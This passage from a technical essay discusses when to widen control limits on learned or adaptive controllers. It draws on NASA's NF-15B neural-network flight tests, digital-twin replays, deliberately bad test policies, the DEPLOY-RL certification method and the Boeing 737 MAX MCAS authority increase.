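The other tests, which Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, reports, made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, the small wings near the nose, responded to the airflow. This lowered the gain of the pitch loop, and if the gain had fallen much further, the aircraft would have become unstable. The network raised the gain again. The table converts Bosworth's margins from decibels to percentages:

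| Canard setting (normal is 1) | Further fall in gain before instability, network off | Network on | Phase margin, network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |

The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate. By both measures the network helped most where the aircraft needed it most.

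But a loop can also become unstable if its gain is too high, and the table doesn't cover that case. At the −1.5 setting, the pilot did a second frequency sweep, moving the stick back and forth faster and faster, without resetting the weights. WQ1 reached −0.5 during this sweep. The network kept raising the loop gain, which reduced the margin before the gain became too high, and Bosworth warns that this could eventually excite vibrations in the airframe. The response matched the reference model better than before but showed signs of a resonance at about 15 radians per second.

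The network was learning from errors that no controller could have removed, because the aircraft can't follow very fast stick movements. Pilots wouldn't move the stick this way in normal flight, but Bosworth notes that gusts or sudden avoidance manoeuvres might have a similar effect.

A log of WQ1's value alone would have shown −0.5 in both tests. The suggestion to raise the limit came from an analysis of the aircraft's response that gave no figures for the stability margin. In the destabilised tests, which measured both, better tracking came with a smaller margin. Raising the limit in the stuck-tail tests might well have reduced the margin too, so the case for raising it was weak until somebody had checked the margin.

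### Why WQ1 kept moving one way

Burken, Hanson and colleagues explain in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* why this kind of weight tended to grow in only one direction. Its input included the output of the conventional controller's error correction. That output depends on the same tracking error as the learning signal *Z*, so the two usually had the same sign.

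In the simplest case, the input is *B* = *cZ* for some positive *c*. The learning rule then becomes

$$\dot W=-G\,\big(c\,Z^2+L\,|Z|\,W\big)$$

The first term is positive whether the error is positive or negative, so the weight always starts by moving down from zero. It stops only at −*c*|*Z*|/*L*, or at its limit if it reaches that first. Larger errors push it further, whatever caused them.

Delay made this worse. Commands took four or five time steps (about 0.05 to 0.06 seconds) to pass between the network and the flight computer. Each stick movement therefore produced an error that the network couldn't remove, and the weight grew. According to Burken and colleagues, the growth could eventually cause oscillations, which produced more error and made the weight grow faster. The oscillations could continue even after the pilot had stopped moving the stick.

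This fault in the learning rule is similar to a faulty model or reward, which an earlier section lists among the general causes of steady pressure. The weight WQ1 would have tended to move toward −0.5 anyway, so its arrival there is poor evidence that the aircraft needed a larger correction.

### The roll weight that stayed put

In the stuck-tail tests, one of the two pilots experienced a pilot-induced oscillation in roll with the network on, meaning that the pilot's corrections were out of step with the aircraft's movements and kept it rolling back and forth. This pilot rated sideways control 7 for two of the three stuck positions, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

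Bosworth and Williams-Hayes investigated with a linear model, simplified from a detailed simulation of the aircraft and its controller. They had checked the model against frequency sweeps in flight, and it predicted most responses well but was less accurate for the pitching caused by sideways stick movements. A linear model can't represent weights that keep changing, so the engineers held the weights constant at the values recorded in flight at the end of the formation task and calculated how the aircraft would respond to the stick. They then changed one weight at a time and repeated the calculation.

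For the flight with the tail stuck 2° from its normal position, most of the odd roll response came from WQ4, a weight that fed roll commands into the pitch axis. The engineers tried two changes:

| Case | WQ4 | Roll weight WP1 | Predicted response to sideways stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| As flown | 0.33 | −0.15 | Abnormal roll |
| WQ4 removed | 0 | −0.15 | More normal roll, but more unwanted pitching |
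| WP1 moved to its limit | 0.33 | −0.50 | Normal roll, with no apparent drawback |

Moving WP1 to its existing limit would apparently have fixed the problem, but the network had used only 30% of the available range. The dead zone had stopped it from learning, because the roll errors stayed below the threshold even during the oscillation and the network treated them as zero. Raising WP1's limit would have made no difference, and a record of which weights had reached their limits would not have included WP1.

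Flight data give the explanation some support. With the tail stuck 4° from normal, the same pilot flew with the next-highest value of WQ4, but WP1 offset its effect. No oscillation occurred, and the pilot gave sideways control a rating of 4. However, the model leaves out the pilot's reactions, which help cause any pilot-induced oscillation, so a normal predicted response makes an oscillation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

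Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report varying WQ4 and WP1, but not WQ1. The engineers could have used this method to get a first estimate of what a higher limit would do, for example by setting WQ1 to −0.7 and calculating the stability margins and the tracking.

In the destabilised tests, Bosworth held the weights at their average over each frequency sweep, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. He calculated the margin by combining them with flight measurements of how the aircraft itself responded to its tail surfaces. Repeating the calculation with weights from different moments showed a loss of margin during the second sweep that a single average could have hidden.

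### Changing the learning rule

Burken and colleagues removed the error correction from the network's inputs rather than just widening the limits on WQ1. Removing it broke the link that had driven the weight in one direction. They also slowed learning during aggressive manoeuvres and made every weight decay gradually unless errors kept renewing it.

The engineers also replaced the dead zones. The old network had a separate dead zone for each input. In roll, one blocked almost everything while another let almost everything through. The new network had a single dead zone for each axis, which in roll ignored errors below 2° per second. When the engineers fed the new network recordings from the earlier flights, the smaller dead zone let through much more of the error that the old network had ignored.

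With the tail stuck at its normal position, the pilots' average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without a neural network, 5 with the original network and 3 with the redesigned one. In a manoeuvre that banked the aircraft from side to side, the largest roll error was about 14° per second without a network, about the same or slightly worse with the original, and 7° per second with the redesign.

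Burken and colleagues caution that definitive ratings would need more data, and since they made several changes at once, the results don't show how much each one helped. Not all the weights settled, either. In the conference version of their paper, Larson and colleagues describe a test with no simulated failure in which four yaw weights kept growing throughout, although they remained far below 1.

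### How this differs from clamping a fixed policy

Unlike a command at a clamp, a weight at its limit doesn't cut off feedback. With WQ1 at −0.5, the network still multiplied every new input by −0.5, so its correction kept changing with the aircraft's response even though the gain was fixed. The fraction of time that WQ1 spent at its limit therefore doesn't measure how often the network had lost control of the aircraft.

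The excess also has no equivalent here, because the learning rule gives only a direction and speed of change for each weight. The log therefore can't show where WQ1 would have stopped without a limit.

Widening the limit would also have produced a different controller. If WQ1 had moved further, the errors would have changed, and the other weights would have learned from those new errors. With a fixed policy, widening the limit changes only the clamp. Even a single F-15 flight could include several noticeably different controllers. Bomben and colleagues report that one pilot found the aircraft much easier to fly after the first 30 seconds in formation, by which time the weights had changed significantly.

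Both pilots also learned to compensate for the stuck tail, which improved the ratings without any change to the controller. With the network off and the tail stuck at its normal position, one pilot's rating for precise formation flying improved from 5 on the first attempt to 3 on a later flight. In formation, the pilots moved the stick diagonally, apparently without noticing, to correct what was essentially a pitch error. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes add that these diagonal movements made pitch and roll errors occur together, which could have affected how the network set its weights.

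## Testing beyond the clamp and deciding whether to widen

NASA's engineers could estimate the effect of a different weight by changing it in a linear model of the F-15. With a fixed policy and a plant on the ground, engineers can run more tests before they widen a clamp. They can replay the trial in a simulator with wider limits, move one limit slightly, disturb the plant on purpose, and run a deliberately bad policy behind the same clamps. The replay and the bad-policy test put nothing at risk, so it makes sense to do them first.

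### Replaying the trial with wider clamps

A shift without clamp contact would have gone the same way with wider clamps, so the uncertainty starts at each contact. A replay estimates how the shift would have continued from there with wider clamps. It needs the frozen policy, a digital twin (a simulator fitted to the particular plant) and a full log, including the plant's state at each contact, any memory the policy keeps, the last applied command and the later disturbances.

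1. Run the twin behind the old clamps and check that it reproduces the trial, including the contacts and the excess.
2. Start the twin from the plant's recorded state at the first contact in each shift.
3. Let the policy control the twin behind the wider clamps until the shift ends, with the recorded weather and load.
4. Count the shifts in which the twin breaches a limit, and note the largest deviation in each.

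Suppose 60 of 300 clean shifts had contact, and the replay predicts breaches in three of those 60. The contact rate alone bounds the failure rate with wider clamps between 0 and 20%. The replay's estimate is 3/300, or 1%.

Recording the largest deviation is useful because a breach count can miss a loop that is slowly getting worse. When engineers replay the unstable tank policy *u* = −3*x* with clamps of ±0.5 and ±1, they find no breaches, but the largest deviation grows from 0.12 in the trial to 0.32 and then 0.64. With a clamp of ±3, the level passes the alarm on the fourth step after the contact. Replaying at ±3 is worthwhile even if the operator only plans to go to ±0.5, since a breach in a simulator does no harm.

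A wrong twin can easily pass the check in step 1. If nobody measured the disturbances, engineers may infer them from the log by counting any change in level that the twin doesn't predict as a disturbance. The inferred disturbances then include the twin's errors. Suppose the twin assumes that commands have only half their real effect. When a command of 0.2 raises the level from −0.08 to 0.12, the twin predicts a rise of 0.1, and the engineers attribute the other 0.1 to a leak. With these imaginary leaks, the twin matches the clamped trial exactly. But at ±3 it predicts a harmless swing between −0.2 and 0.2, whereas the real tank would set off the alarm. The check is informative only if the disturbances come from separate measurements, such as inflow or outdoor temperature.

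The main weakness is that engineers have validated the twin least beyond the clamp, where they most need it to be accurate. A twin fitted to a chiller that never ran above 46°F can reproduce the trial and still miss a humidity problem at 49°F. Engineers can partly address this by calculating how wrong the twin would have to be for its reassuring result to fail. For example, if the policy is *u* = −1.5*x* and one unit of command moves a tank's level by *g*, then without a clamp the deviation *x* is multiplied by 1 − 1.5*g* at each step, so the loop is stable as long as *g* is below 4/3. If the trial gave *g* = 1, the replay's result holds unless commands are at least a third more effective beyond the clamp than inside it. For the gentler policy *u* = −0.5*x*, they would have to be four times as effective, which an engineer who knows the valve can probably rule out.

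Work on robot arms offers a partial precedent. In *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran frozen policies on recorded observations, without moving the robot, and put the resulting actions through a model fitted to human demonstrations. They compared the effort and energy with those in the demonstrations, calculated how stiff the controller beneath the policy should be, and fixed this setting before any evaluation. For policies trained on 20 demonstrations per task, this setting raised the success rate in simulation from 78.5% to 87.9%.

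Replaying logged data through a fitted model can produce useful settings. However, the method can only make the robot softer, which keeps it closer to the demonstrated behaviour than widening a clamp would. Each of its replays also covers one short sequence of actions chosen in advance. In a replay of a clamp contact, the policy has to react to each new state the twin predicts, so errors have more time to build up.

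### Moving one limit on one side

The next test is a small change on the real plant, such as raising the chiller's upper cap from 46 to 47°F with nothing else changed. Before the test, the engineers write down the contact rate, excess and plant response they expect, and how far each may differ from the prediction before they restore the old cap. Afterwards, they compare the results with the predictions.

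The proposal log gives a first forecast. Suppose the policy proposed 46°F or less on 80% of steps, 47°F on 8% and 49°F on 12%.

| | Recorded with the cap at 46°F | Predicted with the cap at 47°F |
|---|---|---|
| Steps saturated | 20% | 12% |
| Mean excess while saturated | 2.2°F | 2.0°F |
| Average applied setpoint | as logged | 0.2°F higher |

If each degree saves 2% of the chiller's power, the average saving is only about 0.4%, which ordinary changes in the weather would hide. It is better to look for the 2% saving in the hours when the chiller actually runs above 46°F.

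The forecast assumes that warmer water doesn't change the proposals. If the policy starts proposing 48 and 50°F, saturation stays at 20% and the excess doesn't fall. In that case, the policy is adding to whatever setpoint it gets, and we can't tell from its proposals so far where it would stop. That would be a good reason to restore the old cap.

Engineers need to write down their predictions before the test because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards. They could credit the wider limit if contact with the clamp falls, blame the weather if it rises, and keep the wider limit either way.

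The test may also end before the policy has used the extra room. If 2% of shifts have contact, there is a 55% chance that 30 shifts will contain none, and it takes 149 shifts to have a 95% chance of at least one. Only shifts in which the applied command went beyond the old limit are evidence about the new range, so the log should list them separately.

A one-degree step also reveals little about the next degree. In the example where humidity starts to climb above 47°F, this test would find no problem. Moving only one side can also hide instability, because the limit on the other side can keep an unstable policy from oscillating, as the tank showed in the comparison with staged insulin systems.

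Operators also need to check that they can safely return to the narrower clamp. On the unstable plant, *x*(*t*+1) = 1.5*x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*), a controller clamped to ±0.2 can recover only from deviations below 0.4. If an operator has widened the clamp to ±1, notices trouble at a deviation of 0.6 and restores the old clamp, the deviation grows to 0.7 at the next step and keeps growing. The operator should bring the deviation below 0.4 before restoring the old clamp.

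### Disturbing the plant on purpose

Shifts in which no proposal reaches a clamp tend to be easy, so engineers can use planned disturbances to add some harder conditions. They list the conditions missing from the record and choose a disturbance that resembles each, such as changing a target, starting a large machine early or opening a valve. They start with a small disturbance, record how the policy responds, then increase the size until the proposals come close to a clamp.

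Suppose routine disturbances never push the tank's level more than 0.1 from its target. With the policy *u* = −0.5*x* and a clamp of ±0.2, deviations up to 0.4 cause no contact with the clamp. Planned pushes of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 therefore provide contact-free evidence for disturbances up to four times as large as the routine ones.

The response to each push can also show that the loop is nearing instability before the policy reaches a limit. With this policy, each deviation is half the one before. If larger pushes produce deviations that change sign and shrink more slowly, the loop is getting closer to instability. An operator who counted only alarms or contacts would miss this.

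The usual formula gives a 95% upper limit of 5% on the failure rate after 59 successful tests. That holds only if the disturbances vary the way real ones do, since 59 identical pushes on quiet mornings provide little more evidence than one. Some conditions are also hard to imitate. Electric heaters can give a building a summer heat load in January, but the chiller still releases its heat into cold air, which is much easier than in August. A plant in production may tolerate only small pushes, so the largest disturbances often remain untested.

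### Running a bad policy behind the same clamps

A clean trial says little about a policy if a bad one would have passed too. To check this, engineers put a deliberately bad policy behind the same clamps in the twin, run it through the same conditions and apply the same pass criteria. This table does so for the tank, with a clamp of ±0.2 and a starting deviation of 0.01:

| Policy | Saturation with no disturbances | Result with no disturbances | Result when a push raises the level by 0.3 every ten steps |
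|---|---|---|---|
| *u* = −0.5*x* (good) | None | Passes | Passes |
| *u* = 0 (does nothing) | None | Passes | Alarm at the fourth push |
| *u* = +0.5*x* (pushes the wrong way) | Only just before the alarm | Alarm at step 13 | Alarm |
| *u* = −3*x* (unstable without a clamp) | Every step from step 3 | Passes | Passes |

The quiet trial catches only the policy that pushes the wrong way. Adding pushes to the trial also catches the policy that does nothing, but the unstable policy still passes. To catch it, the engineers need another criterion, such as a limit on how often the excess may change sign.

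On a real plant the results will be less clear-cut. If good policies pass 95% of simulated trials and bad ones pass 40%, an operator who started with even odds should be about 70% confident that a policy that passes a trial is good. When both kinds pass equally often, as they nearly did behind Sue and colleagues' filter, a pass is no evidence either way.

The choice of bad policy matters because a trial that rejects random commands may still accept a policy whose gain is slightly too high. Versions from early in training, a copy with its gain doubled, and a copy that ignores one sensor are more useful than random commands. The test also depends on the twin, though less than a replay does, because the clamps keep the twin in the range where engineers have checked it.

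### Two opposite rules

Operators could widen a clamp when saturation is low, or when saturation shows that the limit is reducing performance. Both rules seem sensible, but they lead to opposite decisions from the same log.

If widening waits until saturation is low, the old record still applies. If only 6 of 300 clean shifts had contact with the clamps, the failure rate with wider clamps is at most about 4%, and this estimate needs no simulator. The policy has also had the chance to control the plant itself. However, widening a clamp that the policy rarely reaches can improve performance only a little, and a policy that does nothing also meets this rule perfectly because it never reaches the clamps.

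Widening a clamp only where the current limit causes problems avoids taking risks for no benefit. A wider clamp always lets a software fault or a bad sensor move the plant further, however good the policy is. Some clamps are also tight enough to cause failures, as in the tank with the leak. But trials with frequent contact provide the least evidence. With contact in 240 of 300 shifts, the upper limit on the failure rate is 84%.

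The two rules are easier to reconcile if we use them for different purposes. The loss a limit causes helps us choose which limit to consider moving, and the contact rate determines how much of the old record still applies after the move. The direction of the pressure and a replay can supply some of the missing information. Steady pressure on one side, with a cause confirmed by a separate measurement, suggests that the controller needs the room, while alternating pressure suggests that the policy is too aggressive. The replay then estimates how the contact shifts would have ended.

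If these results are good, the operator moves the limit one step. Contact should then become rarer, and the next decision can rest more on contact-free shifts. Low saturation therefore makes more sense as a point at which to stop widening than as a condition for starting. (Google's plan to expand its boundaries as the technology matured didn't specify either rule.)

The table below gives the decisions for a trial of 300 shifts, all clean unless noted. The numbers are illustrative, and a plant where failures are very expensive would need stricter ones.

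| Shifts with contact | Direction | Replay with wider clamps | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing to replay | Hold | More room would have changed nothing, and the policy may be doing nothing |
| 6 | Upper limit only | No breaches | Widen the upper limit if the room is worth having | The contact-rate bound is low even if the twin is wrong |
| 6 | Upper limit only | 3 breaches | Hold | The limit may be preventing rare failures |
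| 60 | Upper limit only, cause confirmed | No breaches | Widen the upper limit by one small step | The limit has a cost, and the replay found no danger |
| 60 | Upper limit only, cause unknown | No breaches | Hold and check the sensors | A faulty sensor would mislead the twin as well |
| 60 | Alternating | 20 breaches | Tighten and retune the policy | The clamp is probably containing an unstable loop |
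| 240 | Alternating | No breaches, but larger swings | Tighten and retune the policy | A further widening may cause a breach |
| 240, many of them failures | Lower limit only, cause confirmed | The failures disappear | Widen the lower limit by one small step | The clamp is too tight for the disturbance |
| Any number | Any | The twin can't reproduce the trial | Hold and fix the twin | The replay is not evidence |

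Even in the fourth row, the step should be small, because no predicted failures in 300 shifts would put the failure rate below about 1% only if the twin is right. On a plant that runs away by itself, tightening the clamp can cause the failure it is supposed to prevent, so the operator should hand control back to the old controller instead.

### DEPLOY-RL

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical procedure for a similar decision, which is whether to let a trained policy run a plant at all rather than how much authority to give it. The possible outcomes are Deploy, No-Deploy (or No-Go) and Abstain, which leaves the plant under a conventional controller.

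The procedure starts with a "contract", a description of the conditions the policy must handle. These are 70% normal and 30% stressful, with sensor noise, delays or drift. For each condition *x*, a simulation gives the policy a score:

$$f(x)=1-\Big(0.5\,v+0.3\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}+0.2\,\frac{t_{\text{rec}}}{H}\Big)$$

Here *v* is the constraint violation rate, CVaR measures how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are, *t*rec is the recovery time, and *H* is the length of the run. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure. This definition is more lenient than an alarm, because a policy could have a violation rate of up to 40% and still pass if the other two terms were zero.

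Simulating every condition would take too long, so the procedure searches for the boundary between passing and failing. A statistical model predicts the score μ(*x*) and its uncertainty σ(*x*), and the next simulation uses the condition with the highest value of

$$a(x)=-\,|\mu(x)-0.8|+\beta\,\sigma(x)+\gamma\,w(x)$$

The first term gives more weight to conditions near the boundary, the second to poorly understood ones, and the third to those that are common under the contract. This search needed 152 simulations per policy, compared with 185 for the next-best method and 280 to 320 for two others.

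A neural network, the certifier, then turns the search results into a predicted risk *p̂*. To allow for the certifier's errors, Jang and colleagues tested it on 500 other policies, each of which they had labelled unsafe if it failed in more than 5% of fresh contract conditions. These errors determine a safety margin *q*, and the decision is

$$\text{Deploy if } \hat p+q\le 0.05,\qquad \text{No-Deploy if } \hat p>0.05,\qquad \text{otherwise Abstain}$$

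The method guarantees at most a 10% chance that a policy is both unsafe and deployed. The share of deployed policies that are unsafe can be higher. If the procedure deployed only 30% of policies, up to a third of those could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee.

The margin is also nearly all-or-nothing. A safe calibration policy contributes an error of zero, and an unsafe one contributes 1 − *p̂*, so an unsafe policy with a predicted risk of 10% contributes 0.9. The margin *q* is the 451st smallest of the 500 errors. If 50 or more errors are at least 0.9, *q* is too, and no policy can be deployed, which leaves the guarantee safe but useless. In practice, the method needs a certifier that rarely predicts a low or moderate risk for unsafe policies.

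Jang and colleagues tested the method on two simulated processes. One is a private digital twin of a paper machine with 18 sensors and 3 actuators, which must keep the paper's weight within 2% of target and its moisture within 1.5%. The other is the Tennessee Eastman process, a public chemical plant benchmark with 52 measurements, 12 actuators and 21 kinds of disturbance. On average, 4.4% of the deployed policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method. The method gave a definite answer for 88.6% of policies and abstained on the rest.

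These figures got worse when the researchers changed the conditions or removed parts of the method:

| Test | Deployed policies that were unsafe |
|---|---|
| Full method, conditions as in the contract | 4.4% |
| Conditions differ from the contract by 10% | 7.2% |
| Conditions differ by 30% | 19.4% |
| Conditions differ by 30%, with regular recalibration | 9.2% |
| Certifier transferred between the two processes | 12 to 15% |
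| No weighting by the contract | 8.2% |
| No active search | 12.0% |
| No option to abstain | 16.4% |

The option to abstain made the biggest difference of the three components, which supports having a "hold" outcome for clamps too.

The guarantee assumes that the new policy is like a random draw from the same source as the 500 calibration policies, which Jang and colleagues produced by combining 18 training configurations with 28 random seeds. A policy that an operator picked because it did best in a clamped trial would not meet this assumption. The test data must also be separate from the data used in the search and in training the certifier.

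To apply the method to a clamp, engineers would have to run the policy and all the calibration policies with the proposed wider limits in place. They could take the contract's weather and loads from the clamped trial. The result would still apply only to the simulator, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend validating the twin and running the policy in shadow mode, in which its proposals are not carried out. Shadow mode would reveal unusual proposals, but not how the plant would respond to them.

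### What carries over after a widening

Once the operator has moved a limit, some of the old evidence still applies and some of it doesn't:

| Evidence from the earlier trial | After the clamp is wider |
|---|---|
| Sensors, network, units and software have worked | Still applies |
| Contact-free shifts were clean | Still applies to similar conditions, if the policy is unchanged |
| Shifts with contact were clean | Applies only up to the first contact |
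| Contact rate, excess and direction | Measure again at the new limit |
| The twin matches the plant | Applies inside the old limits; check again beyond them |
| The fallback takes over successfully | Test again from the states that the plant can now reach |
| A stuck sensor or runaway command does limited harm | Assess again, because the command can now go further |

This affects how operators should spend their testing time. Suppose all 300 earlier shifts were clean, and the controller touched the clamp in all 60 hot shifts but in none of the 240 mild ones. The operator widens the clamp and runs 100 more clean shifts, 20 of them hot. For mild weather, the 240 old shifts and 80 new ones put the failure rate below 0.9%. For hot weather, only the 20 new shifts count, and they put the failure rate below 14%. Another month of mild weather would hardly help, so before deciding on the next step,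 the operator should either wait for summer or arrange disturbances that resemble summer conditions.

It is also better to change the clamp and retrain the policy at different times, because the contact-free shifts don't carry over to a retrained policy.

### The authority of MCAS

Engineers gave a control function on the Boeing 737 MAX airliner more authority but reassessed the hazards too narrowly. The function, MCAS, was conventional rather than learned. It pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, when a sensor indicated the nose was too high relative to the airflow.

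According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the original MCAS design could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing raised this limit to 2.5 degrees and allowed MCAS to act at lower speeds. This is comparable to widening a clamp because it restricts a controller's performance.

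The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation rather than to the total movement. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, explains that if a pilot used the trim switches to counter MCAS and the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS could move the stabiliser again after five seconds. An operator who reads a clamp's value should check whether it limits each command or their total.

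Boeing reassessed the hazard by having pilots try the new version in a motion simulator, and kept the rating of "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". But the NTSB found that the simulations reproduced only the stabiliser's movement, without the sensor failure that could cause it. So pilots didn't face the several other warnings that a false reading would set off, or the extra workload. False readings activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in 2019. The pilots didn't respond as Boeing had assumed, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

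JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the certification plans and a preliminary safety assessment did not describe the extension of MCAS to low speeds. The review's chair wrote that MCAS had gone from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

Accounts differ on how much the FAA knew. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports a government inspector general's finding that Boeing gave the FAA no documents detailing the increase in power, although the FAA's flight-test staff knew about it. Boeing told the House Transportation Committee that it had informed the FAA of the wider operating range many times.

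AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned* quotes an FAA spokesman's explanation, given to the New York Times, of why the agency did not require a further safety assessment. He said the change did not affect high-speed cruise, which the FAA considered the most critical phase of flight, and that larger control movements are often necessary at low speed. That explains why MCAS needed more authority when working properly, but not how much harm it could do with a false sensor reading.

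Flight testing also gave a warning in June 2016, less than three months after Boeing approved the redesign, when MCAS repeatedly counteracted a test pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft at low speed. The House Transportation Committee quotes an engineer who asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, but added that a pilot who kept counteracting MCAS could gradually end up with the stabiliser far out of position. The committee notes that this happened on both aircraft that crashed.
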